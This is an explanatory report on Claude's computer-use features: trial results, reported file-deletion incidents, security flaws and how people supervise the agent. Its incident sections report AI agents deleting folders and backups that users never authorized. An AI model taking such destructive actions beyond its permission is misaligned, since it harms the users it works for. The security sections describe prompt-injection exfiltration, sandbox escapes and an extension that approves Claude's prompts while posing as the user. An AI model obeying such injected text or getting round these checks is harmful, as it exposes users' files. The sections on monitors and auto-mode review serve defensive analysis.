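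The claim that Claude's screen control works about half the time often comes from a test of a different feature, Dispatch. John Voorhees of the Apple-focused publication MacStories tried 13 tasks with Dispatch and concluded that it was "about a 50/50 shot whether what you try will work." His article, *Hands-On with Claude Dispatch for Cowork*, was published on 17 March, the day Dispatch came out and six days before Anthropic released screen control.

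| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Worked (6) | Find a screenshot containing certain words; show that screenshot again later; summarize the latest note in Notion, a note-taking service; list the day's Notion notes; add a link to Notion; summarize the latest email |
| Partly worked (1) | Find screenshots of Apple's Shortcuts app |
| Failed (6) | Open Shortcuts; send a screenshot by iMessage; list unfinished tasks in Todoist, a to-do app; list Terminal sessions; show a food order open in Safari; get the address of the page open in Safari |

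The successes all involved files or online services. Five of the six failures involved another program on the Mac, and the sixth was an authorization error with Todoist. Dispatch had little way to operate other programs at the time, and screen control was meant to provide one. Under the access rules Anthropic now documents, Claude could open Shortcuts and use Messages with full control, and could at least look at Safari and Terminal. So the trial may be better evidence of why Anthropic added screen control than of how well it works.

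None of the failures Voorhees listed damaged anything. Most were obvious at once because the requested action didn't happen. The partial success was harder to spot because Claude returned images with "shortcuts" in the file name instead of pictures of the app, and a user who didn't open them might have thought the search had worked. Dispatch was also so slow that Voorhees queued several requests before realizing that Claude was working on all of them. This did no harm with searches, but it could duplicate payments or messages.

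Within days, two outlets had applied the verdict on Dispatch to Claude's screen control. VentureBeat accurately described the trial as a test of Dispatch, but under the heading "Claude's computer use works about half the time." Its article, which covered the 23 March announcement, also said the review had appeared "the same day as the announcement". VibecodedThis, in *Claude Can Now Use Your Computer*, wrongly applied the verdict to screen control and also wrongly said that the feature runs inside a sandboxed virtual machine.

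Even as a measure of Dispatch alone, 13 tasks are too few to establish much. Dispatch succeeded at six of them, or 46%. If the tasks were a random sample of what people ask for, the true success rates that fit this result reasonably well would run from roughly 23% to 71% (a 95% confidence interval, calculated by the standard Wilson method). Counting the partial success as a full one moves the range to between 29% and 77%. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points would take about 385 tasks.

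The tasks weren't a random sample. One person chose them and tried them on one Mac, on the first day of an early release. Voorhees was giving readers an impression and didn't present it as a measurement.

*I used Claude's new Dispatch feature for a month* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Dispatch could summarize the latest email, handle the Notion tasks and retrieve an earlier screenshot, but had trouble opening Shortcuts or sending a screenshot outside the Claude app. These tasks and results are nearly the same as those in MacStories' list, so it would be unwise to count them as separate evidence. Gioino adds that Dispatch was sometimes slower than finding the file by hand in the Downloads folder. Fortune's IT department had insisted on a spare laptop for the trial.

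### Trials of screen control itself

Reviewers who tried the feature after 23 March were mostly more positive about it, but their reports have a different weakness because Claude may not have been using the screen. Artificial Corner's *Claude Can Now Click, Type, and Navigate Your Computer Apps* noted that in its examples Claude avoided the screen as much as possible and mostly used the Chrome extension. Anthropic designed Claude to work this way, so someone can enable computer use, watch Claude complete a task, and credit a feature that Claude never used.

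The most detailed favorable report is *Claude's New Mac Agent Handled My Entire Email Workflow*, a post on the Mac Power Users forum. The poster, who works at a school, asked Claude to open Gmail, find an archived email full of data, summarize it in a new message to two colleagues, ask them for comparable figures, and save the result as a draft. The poster wrote that Claude did all of this "flawlessly", with the right recipients and subject line, and the draft needed only minor edits. But Claude may have used its Gmail connector rather than the browser or the screen, and the poster doesn't mention which.

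The poster's instructions made the trial fairly safe. Because Claude saved a draft instead of sending the email, the poster would have seen a wrong recipient before anyone else did. A misread figure would have been harder to catch without checking the original email. Another forum member asked how anyone could be sure that Claude wouldn't send the message anyway. The poster replied that trust had to be earned, and that staff had also sent emails they shouldn't have.

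A single success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails half the time would still succeed on its first trial half the time, and people are more likely to post about impressive results.

The headline of ZDNET's review used the word "flawlessly" but also mentioned "only two minor issues." Briefly's *I let Claude AI control my Mac, and it worked flawlessly*, a short summary of the review, gives spreadsheet data entry as an example of what Claude can do but doesn't describe the two issues or how the reviewer noticed them. Those details would matter more than the headline, because a "minor" issue could be a slow response or a wrong number in one cell that the reviewer happened to see.

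In Tom's Guide's *I tried Claude's new Cowork feature*, Amanda Caswell sent Claude a task from a phone and found it finished on returning to the laptop. Caswell reported no errors but didn't specify the task. Because nobody was watching, an error would have shown up only in the finished work, and Caswell told readers not to skip reviewing it. The article ends with doubts about whether it is worth having an AI do a task "just to go back and review the work afterwards." It probably is when the result is easy to check, such as a folder of sorted files, but properly checking a report that draws on 20 documents could take as long as writing it.

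The newsletter AI Business Insights summarized a longer trial by a Reddit user who left Claude working on a Mac. Claude sorted more than 40 files correctly. The user put its reliability at about 80% on simple tasks and 50% on complex ones, and found that long jobs could fail without any notice. These are one person's estimates, reported second-hand, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, although the benchmarks also show a drop from simple to complex tasks. The silent failures are more worrying, because a person who gets no error message may assume the job is done and not fix the problem until someone asks for the result.

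The same user advised against leaving Claude to handle tasks where a wrong click has consequences, such as making purchases or sending email. Each click took two to five seconds, so the clicks alone for a 30-field form would take one to two and a half minutes. This is slow, but it gives someone at the desk time to intervene.

By September, Furze (2026) had tried Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simple jobs, most of which came up during the writing of the article *Computer Using AI is Solved*, and judged that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved." The short-task scores also support this judgment, and assessments from March are now badly out of date. However, agents were already strongest at simple jobs.

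Even careful trials like these are likely to miss rare accidents. Suppose Claude did serious damage in one task out of 500. Reviewers who tried 100 tasks in total would have an 82% chance of seeing none. If 100,000 people each gave Claude one such task, about 200 of them would suffer serious damage.

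## Reported file losses and security flaws

Accidents too rare to show up in reviewers' trials usually become public when a user posts about one. A well-documented case proves that an accident can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because people seldom post about similar tasks that went fine, and nobody knows how many there were. Likewise, a security researcher's demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried it out.

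Most known cases involve Cowork's file tools, its virtual machine or Dispatch. The most widely reported file loss happened six weeks before Anthropic released screen control.

### The family photos

On 7 February 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1441*), the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organize the desktop of his wife's computer. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, he also gave Claude permission to delete temporary Office files. Claude then tried to rename something and deleted a folder of photos his wife had taken over 15 years, including pictures of their children and friends' weddings. The folder held more than 15,000 photos, according to NDTV.

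Claude itself reported the mistake. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude explained that its script had run a deletion command on what it thought was "a separate empty folder," but the folder contained the photos.

The deleted files weren't in the Trash because the command Claude used removes files directly, whereas Finder moves them to the Trash. NDTV reports that Time Machine (the Mac's backup program) and standard disk recovery also failed to restore them. Davidov then called Apple, whose support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature for retrieving deleted files. He posted that he was watching tens of thousands of them load.

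Apple gives users 30 days to recover deleted files from iCloud, except those they have permanently removed (*Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*). The recovery therefore depended on iCloud having a copy and on Davidov acting within that time. If Claude hadn't reported the error, Davidov could easily have gone more than 30 days without opening a folder of old photos.

Davidov had approved deleting only temporary Office documents, and neither article mentions Claude asking about photos. His approval was only an instruction to Claude. Apparently nothing in the software checked that the files Claude deleted were the ones he had approved.

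A second prompt might not have saved the photos either. Claude had mistaken the folder for an empty one, so it would probably have asked for permission to delete an empty folder, and most people would approve. Approval prompts are least useful when Claude has misunderstood the situation, because they may repeat the misunderstanding.

The whole account comes from Davidov's own posts and screenshot. The AI Incident Database calls the deletion alleged and lists only NDTV's report. Still, the details are specific and fit how the command works. Davidov later advised keeping Cowork away from anything "hard to repair."

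### Losses with newer models

Later models have made similar mistakes. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Another developer lost a 700 GB home folder that month while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety system had earlier switched the session to the older Opus 4.8, which may have contributed to the loss.

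The largest reported loss by number of files came in September, when Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechRadar's coverage, says the developer had told Claude to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 jobs went without trouble. In the last one, Claude had to clear out a test copy containing 614 folders that were links to the working files. It followed the links and deleted the files there.

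Claude also deleted the stored history that the developer could have used to restore the files. That history was on the same computer, where Claude could access it.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes on 4 November after asking Claude to renumber some pages. He recovered them because the online storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes an apology in which Claude blamed "my own carelessness." It is unclear which Claude product Baude was using.

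These cases show that newer models still delete files by mistake, despite better scores on computer tasks. In the three cases with enough detail to tell, Claude misjudged what a folder was before deleting it. It's unclear from these cases whether newer models make such mistakes more or less often, because many more people may have been using them.

### A crash without a loss

Stephen Toback's *What Claude Cowork Actually Does* describes a much milder failure at Duke University in February. Toback was using Cowork to turn a PDF receipt into a cover sheet for an expense report when the internet connection dropped for a couple of minutes and Cowork hung. Restarting the app and the computer didn't fix it, so Toback had to clear all the app's stored data.

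Toback didn't report losing any files. Finished work was safe because Cowork saves it as ordinary files in the user's folder, but the session existed only on that Mac. Toback's explanation was that the virtual machine kept running locally after losing contact with the model in Anthropic's cloud. This is plausible, but it came partly from a conversation with Claude on another computer and wasn't a proper diagnosis.

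Screen control also requires a connection to the model for every decision. If the connection drops after Claude has filled in half a form or renamed 20 of 40 files, the Mac stays in that state until Claude or the user resumes the task. Even an otherwise harmless fault can ruin a job with a deadline, especially if the user is out.

### Has screen control destroyed anything?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented case of a Cowork or Claude Code user losing files or money through screen control. The closest case is Anthropic's own loss of a screen recording in 2024. Screen control can't be ruled out as the cause of Baude's loss, but Claude would normally use its file tools to renumber pages.

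The lack of cases is mildly reassuring. One reason for it may be that Claude uses the screen only as a last resort. Another may be that clicking is slow. The Reddit user's Mac took two to five seconds for each click, whereas Claude Code deleted more than 460 files a second in the September case. A person watching the screen has some chance of stopping a series of bad clicks.

But losses from screen control would be harder to recognize, since the Mac's records may not distinguish Claude's actions from the user's. Many such mistakes would also be small, such as one wrong figure in a budget, and less likely to make the news than a law professor's missing lecture notes.

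### Files sent to a stranger's account

The first security case came two days after Cowork's launch in January, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated that a document with hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's confidential files to an attacker. The victim had to connect a folder containing the files and then give Claude the attacker's document, but Claude needed no approval to send them. The file stolen in the demonstration was a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers.

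Cowork blocked most outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's, which it needed to work. The files went through that address to the attacker's Anthropic account. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for the main demonstration, but Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records in a second test.

PromptArmor says the researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025, but places the flaw in Claude Code.

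Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor, quoting Simon Willison, replied that it wasn't fair to ask this of people who don't program. PromptArmor had the better argument, because a user who saw no prompt and couldn't see the hidden text had little evidence that anything was wrong.

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine in response. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, and Cowork now rejects requests to Anthropic's address that use someone else's credentials. In its account, Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

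### Two ways past the virtual machine

In July, two companies reported flaws in Cowork's virtual machine. One of them, Armadin, took full control of the virtual machine on Windows and removed the limits on which internet addresses it could reach, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). An attacker could do this only if they could already run software on the victim's PC.

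Armadin reported the flaw on 20 March. Four days later, Anthropic replied that the flaw didn't count as a security issue because of that precondition. SiliconANGLE doesn't mention a fix.

Anthropic's position is reasonable, because someone who can already run programs on a PC can usually read the user's files and so gains little from taking over a virtual machine (a simulated computer) inside it. Armadin argues that virtual machines used to be a tool for developers, and that putting them on nontechnical staff's computers creates places that security software can't monitor well. Anthropic concedes in its own account of Cowork's design that the isolation that contains Claude also keeps a company's monitoring software out. The flaw might therefore help an intruder hide on a PC they can already access, but it wouldn't give them that access.

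Anthropic has fixed at least one other flaw that required local access to the PC. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes this flaw, which was in the same Windows service. Anthropic may have treated the two differently because this one could give an ordinary user greater powers over the PC itself, whereas Armadin's gave control of the virtual machine.

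The Mac flaw, which Accomplish AI named SharedRoot, was more serious for the owner's files. After the researchers connected one folder to Cowork and sent a short message, Claude escaped the virtual machine and could read and change files across the Mac, including login keys, "with no permission prompt anywhere." The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Claude could reach anything the logged-in user could.

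An attacker would have needed a Mac running Cowork locally, a virtual machine whose version of Linux had a particular flaw, and some way to give Claude instructions. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that a fix for the Linux flaw came out in mid-June, before Accomplish AI published its findings on 23 July.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, according to The Next Web, which doesn't give the company's reasons. Cowork's next version ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoided the problem, but people who kept running it locally stayed exposed unless they changed some technical settings. Accomplish AI argues that the flaw should be taken seriously because Cowork's users had chosen a folder and reasonably believed that Claude could reach nothing else. Anthropic had written that nothing on the computer outside that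 folder was visible from inside the original virtual machine.

Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed, meaning that they ran Cowork locally. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, repeats the number in a way that could suggest all of these people had their files read, but the escape was a demonstration by researchers.

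### Dispatch and the browser extension

The most recent flaw matters most for people who leave Claude working while they are out. In November, the security company Forever Security showed that a browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on a victim's computer. The attack required that the extension could run scripts on Claude's website, and that the victim had Dispatch turned on and was signed in to both the website and the desktop app. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) notes that the extension could be a legitimate one that had received a compromised update.

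In the test, Claude hesitated over the request but went ahead after the extension, posing as the user, reassured it. Claude's approval prompts appeared on the web page the extension controlled, so the extension could approve them. The test only opened the Calculator app, but the researchers said the same access could have let an attacker steal files. They reported no real attacks.

Forever Security reported this flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. On 13 October, Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, the researchers said the flaw was still exploitable, and the Dispatch help page didn't mention the retirement.

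Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that retiring Dispatch won't solve the underlying problem. Being signed in to a website doesn't prove that a person gave a particular command, yet other Claude features also let the web direct an agent on a computer. Weizman says extensions can attack Cowork sessions and Claude Code's Remote Control in the same way, but hasn't published a test of either. Forever Security sells protection for company computers, which gives it a reason to stress this wider danger, but Anthropic judged the Dispatch flaw to be real.

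### The cases side by side

The dates below are from 2026. For security flaws, they show when the researchers published.

| Date | Case | Part of the product | Did screen control play a role? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | PromptArmor | Cowork's network limits | No | Fixed |
| February | Davidov's photos | Cowork, using a command | No | Recovery through iCloud |
| February | Duke crash | Cowork's desktop app | No | App data cleared, no file loss reported |
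| July | Armadin | Cowork's virtual machine on Windows | No | Anthropic didn't consider it a security issue |
| July | SharedRoot | Cowork's virtual machine on Macs | No | No direct fix, but cloud tasks avoid it |
| August | Two home folders | Probably Claude Code | No sign of it | Both folders deleted |
| September | 48,000 files | Claude Code | No sign of it | Working files and their history deleted |
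| November | Forever Security | Dispatch | No | Still open in early November |
| November | Baude's notes | Unclear | Unclear | Recovery through Dropbox |

### What carries over to the screen

When Claude works through the screen, it can still make the mistakes that led to the file losses, such as taking a full folder for an empty one or originals for copies. But if it had tidied the Davidovs' desktop in Finder, the photos would have gone to the Trash first, and Davidov could have recovered them unless Claude had also emptied the Trash.

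Per-app approval has the same weakness as Davidov's approval. He gave it for a particular purpose, but the software allowed much more. Cowork's deletion prompt wouldn't help because it doesn't cover screen control.

PromptArmor's hidden text might work less well against screen control, because it was too small and pale for a person to notice and probably wouldn't show clearly in a screenshot. Instructions in plain view could still work. An attacker who took over Claude while it was controlling the screen wouldn't need a flaw in Cowork's network limits to get the files out, because Claude could email them from any mail app the user had approved.

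The two virtual machine flaws matter less for screen control, which doesn't run inside a virtual machine. SharedRoot was alarming because it gave Claude broad access to the Mac without the user's permission. A user who approves Finder gives Claude much of the same access, but only after a warning.

The Dispatch flaw is more worrying because per-app approval protects people only if an attacker can't answer the prompts for them. Forever Security tested the flaw with commands rather than clicks, but if requests to control Finder or Mail appear on a web page, a hostile extension on that page might be able to approve them too. Nobody has published a test of this.

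### What the move to the cloud changes

In October, Anthropic moved Cowork tasks on personal plans to its servers, along with the virtual machine. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an explanation of the change by Rieseberg, of Anthropic.

SharedRoot no longer affects new tasks, because their virtual machine is no longer on the Mac. *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* (Legouge, 2026) reports that tasks already started locally stay on the Mac and can be continued there. Those older tasks could still be at risk if their virtual machine never received the Linux fix.

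The move to the cloud should also make a repeat of the Davidov case less likely, because a bad deletion command there would normally delete a copy of the photos rather than the originals on the Mac. Claude can still change the originals through the desktop app, and the move doesn't protect people who use Claude Code on their own computers.

An intruder might still be able to exploit the flaw Armadin reported after the owner's tasks move off the computer, because the flaw depends on a service that Claude Desktop installs on Windows. Armadin recommended that companies that don't need Cowork uninstall the desktop app, which removes the service.

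The move doesn't fix the Dispatch problem and may extend it. People can now direct Cowork from any browser where they are signed in, which is the kind of access Weizman's warning about Cowork sessions concerns. Screen control still acts on the user's own Mac, so a command sent from a compromised browser could cause clicks on that Mac even if it is in another building.

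## How people supervise Claude and what critics say of leaving it alone

Anthropic relies on users to catch some of what its safeguards miss by approving apps, watching for odd behavior and stopping Claude when something looks wrong. The best records of how people do this come from Claude Code, whose users approve or refuse individual commands. These records give some idea of how much protection a person adds, but Claude Code users are mostly programmers, so the records don't show how Cowork users behave while Claude controls a Mac.

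### Why people click Allow

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in May that users approved roughly 93% of these requests. Three months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic blames part of this on approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. Most requests are harmless, so reading a command rarely changes the decision to click Allow. People stop reading, and then approve dangerous requests as quickly as harmless ones.

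The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If 95 of every 100 requests were sound, a careful person would approve 95% of them, which is more than Anthropic's users did in the first report. To know whether users approved requests out of care or habit, you would need to know how many should have been refused. Anthropic concedes that most were probably safe. It also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that people object more when they read what they are asked to approve. But someone may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the two rates aren't really comparable.

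Anthropic then tested whether people pay attention to permission requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

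Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That drop fits approval fatigue, but the 17% is more worrying because even fairly fresh reviewers missed about five in six. Many probably never read the requests closely. The test environment put no real files at risk, and people may be more careful on their own computers. Anthropic also published the study to justify changing Claude Code's default. Even so, people at home would have to do several times better than the testers for their approval to be strong protection.

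### From approving to watching

As programmers gain experience, they more often let Claude work without individual approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing a February 2026 Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run this way in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who have completed roughly 750 sessions.

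Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that they did so in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. The study interprets both trends as one change in method, from checking each action before it happens to letting Claude work and stepping in when users see a need.

That reading is plausible, though settings may explain part of the pattern. Everyone started with the default of approving each action, and it takes time to find the alternative and decide to use it. The interruptions are also hard to interpret, because people may have caught a mistake or only had more to say. A higher rate also doesn't show that they interrupted at the right moments.

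Many programmers have turned off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

These habits carry over only partly to screen control. Cowork asks once per app in each session, so someone who approves three apps in an afternoon gets far fewer than the fifty requests that wore down the testers. The requests are also easier to answer. Anthropic argues that people who don't program shouldn't be expected to judge a command that finds and deletes files, but anyone can understand a request to use Finder. However, a single approval can cover many actions. Once the user has approved Finder, Claude might not ask again before it moves or deletes files there, so the user's protection depends on watching what it does.

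Watching a screen should be easier than reading commands, since most people would notice Claude opening the wrong folder if they were looking. But Claude now works in background windows on recent versions of macOS, so a person can sit at the Mac for the whole task without supervising any of it.

### An automatic reviewer

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which another AI model reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. It introduced the mode for Claude Code in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

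1. A scanner checks what Claude reads, such as files and web pages. If the content looks like an attack, the scanner adds a warning for Claude.
2. Before Claude takes an action that could do real damage, the reviewing model makes a quick decision and leans toward blocking.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the model reasons about it at more length and either confirms the block or lets the action through.
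4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of what Claude has read. Withholding the explanations prevents Claude from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholding the contents keeps an attacker's text away from the reviewer.

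Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user had authorized. It failed to stop about 17% of them. In a separate sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The 0.4% figure is fairly precise, but because the first test had only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

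What these rates mean in practice depends on how often Claude overreaches, which they don't measure. Suppose it does so in ten of every 1,000 actions:

10 × 0.83 = 8.3 overreaching actions stopped

10 × 0.17 = 1.7 overreaching actions let through

990 × 0.004 ≈ 4 harmless actions blocked

Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Overreaching actions in 1,000 | Stopped | Let through | Harmless actions blocked |
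|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 41.5 | 8.5 | 3.8 |

If Claude rarely overreaches, most blocks are false alarms, so a block gives the user little reason to think anything was wrong. If it overreaches often, several bad actions get through in every thousand. Their severity matters more than their number, since one might rename a scratch file and another might delete the only copy of a thesis.

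When the reviewer missed an overreaching action, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer could misread Davidov's approval for deleting temporary Office files in the same way.

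In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that it had allowed. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and the 52 real cases were probably subtler. Anthropic had written earlier that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. That is compatible with the study's results, because few people review every action carefully.

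Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the job was, and an AI model graded the harm.

In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on personal and Team plans. The figures for auto mode come from code and commands, though, and clicks are harder to review. A deletion command names what it will delete, but a reviewer can't interpret a click without seeing the screen. In Cowork, auto mode's reviewer has access to the latest screenshot, which should help it judge a click. But the screenshot may include an attacker's text, which Anthropic took care to keep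 out of the reviewer's input in Claude Code. Testing is needed to find out whether this makes the reviewer easier to fool.

### When nobody is at the Mac

When Claude runs through Dispatch or a scheduled task, nobody is at the computer to press Esc. If Claude clicked every two to five seconds, it would make 720 to 1,800 clicks an hour. Nobody would check every click, but someone glancing at the screen occasionally might notice, for example, that Claude had strayed from the invoices into the tax folder.

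Users who are away from their computer have a harder time catching Claude sending a file to the wrong person. In Anthropic's launch video, Claude attaches a pitch deck to a meeting. If it opened the wrong meeting, a user at the desk could notice before it attached the file, but a user on a train might not find out until a confused guest replied.

An automatic reviewer may not catch this mistake either. The version in Claude Code doesn't receive the results of Claude's searches, so when the user hasn't named a target, it can't distinguish one Claude looked up from one Claude made up. If the user has asked Claude to send the deck to "the client," the reviewer has little basis for detecting that an email is addressed to the wrong client.

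Dispatch users get a phone notification when Claude needs a go-ahead or has finished. But they have to answer without the Mac in front of them, and a request to use Mail makes more sense to someone who can see what Claude was just doing. On its Dispatch help page, Anthropic warns that a bad instruction or a phishing link could lead to actions that are "difficult or impossible to undo." It asks people to find out beforehand which files and accounts Claude can reach and how to cut off its access quickly, and to be comfortable with what the agents "could do, not just what you intend them to do."

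That standard is stricter than it sounds. A person who asks Claude to export one slide deck intends very little, but if Claude already has access to Finder and Mail, it could do much more before the person gets home.

Scheduled tasks need even less from the user, because Claude starts them by itself. They run in the cloud, even when the user's computer is off, though they can't use its screen then. Anthropic gives separate advice for them:

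- Start with low-risk jobs, such as summaries.
- Don't schedule tasks that use sensitive files, send messages, buy things or do anything else that is hard to undo.
- Check the results after each run.
- Pause or delete tasks that are no longer needed.

The second point matters most, because checking results can stop an error from recurring but can't prevent the first one. Checking still matters for harmless-looking jobs. If a weekly report is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong report in a year is about 41%. People may also tire of checking, as they tire of approving commands, and after 30 good reports few will compare the 31st with its sources.

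Borah argues that an attacker could also exploit scheduling, because a planted instruction that works once could create a task that reads files and sends them out every night until somebody finds it. Borah wrongly treats Dispatch as the name of the scheduling feature, but the argument holds for scheduled tasks. The attack is a possibility, and Borah doesn't report an actual case. Borah recommends that companies treat every new scheduled task as a high-priority alert. Home users can do a simpler check by looking through their scheduled tasks for any they didn't create.

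### What the critics object to

Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, wrote that it wasn't fair for Anthropic to tell people who don't program to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection." He was writing in January, when Cowork still ran in a virtual machine, and he credited Anthropic for the sandbox and its honest warnings. The objection is stronger for screen control, which has no sandbox. Claude reads many screens during a normal task, and it is hard to say what a suspicious click looks like.

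Even specialists don't always supervise Claude. In the same post, Willison admits to habitually running Claude Code with its permission checks off. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, says he usually approves specific commands and understands the temptation to approve everything at once. These are two people's accounts, but they fit Anthropic's findings from its usage data.

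Alpert's main complaint is that modern desktop systems don't put strong barriers between the programs running on them. A program on a Mac can often reach much of what its owner can, while phones keep apps further apart. Alpert was writing about this generation of agents as a whole, six months before Anthropic released screen control, and the Mac's all-or-nothing permission for clicking and typing supports the argument.

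AppleInsider told readers to skip the feature. It argued that tools like this mainly give attackers more to target, and that letting an AI into a Mac's files is nearly the same as letting in another user. The comparison is useful because most people would think hard before giving a stranger an account on their Mac, but Claude can have more access than that stranger would. Someone with a separate account couldn't normally open the owner's mail, while Claude can if the owner approves the mail app.

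Others object to leaving a tool known to make errors unsupervised. Orland (2026), in *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks*, thought it reasonable to be alarmed at an error-prone tool exploring a desktop. In the Mac Power Users forum thread *Anthropic is giving Claude the ability to use your Mac for you*, one member called it "brave", by which they meant suicidally reckless, to let an AI with a consistent error rate change anything unsupervised. Another, who teaches undergraduates, said that many students had wrecked their laptops by installing OpenClaw, the free rival, and had to wipe them. The teacher wrote that these students had thought only about the benefits. MacStories, which actually tried Dispatch, also concluded that it wasn't reliable enough to use away from the desk.

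Some of the most quoted warnings are about OpenClaw and similar programs, not Claude. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote that agents with access to a person's computer and files blur the line between a trusted co-worker and an insider threat. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, reported advice from the researcher Shea-Blymyer that the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw for now. OpenClaw gives users more freedom and less protection than Anthropic does, so it would be wrong to quote this advice as a verdict on Cowork. The insider comparison applies best to Cowork, because an agent that an attacker has redirected acts through the owner's own accounts.

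None of these critics measured how often unattended control goes wrong. They reason from how the software works and how people behave. Their reasoning is mostly sound, but a Mac owner can't use it to estimate whether to expect trouble once a month or once in ten years. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac* argued that users would tolerate frequent failures only as long as they stayed minor. People who have had only minor failures so far could easily take that as proof that the tool is safe.

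### The case for leaving it alone

Critics object to leaving Claude to work alone, which is also what customers pay for. Caswell of Tom's Guide wrote that Dispatch and computer use were the first AI tools that "genuinely felt like I wasn't part of the process anymore." If Claude needs 20 minutes for a task that would take someone ten, and they have to watch every click, they would be better off doing it themselves.

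Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* makes the same point about programmers, who can't start a large job and walk away if Claude keeps stopping to ask. Too many questions may be dangerous as well as tedious. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, argue that people who get too many requests stop reading them. Like Anthropic, they had a product to promote, since they were announcing their own automatic reviewer, but the experiment with paid testers supports their claim.

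A better argument for leaving Claude alone is that a sandbox that blocks outgoing messages blocks the thousandth as reliably as the first, even when nobody is watching. When Anthropic put a sandbox around Claude Code's commands, permission requests fell by 84%, because Claude could work freely inside it. The company concludes that developers can supervise less once the boundary is tight. It also says that the strength of the boundary should depend on how well the user can judge what Claude is doing, and that people who can't read commands need a limit that is always on. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's account of its sandboxes, having often complained that such products are rarely documented well enough to trust.

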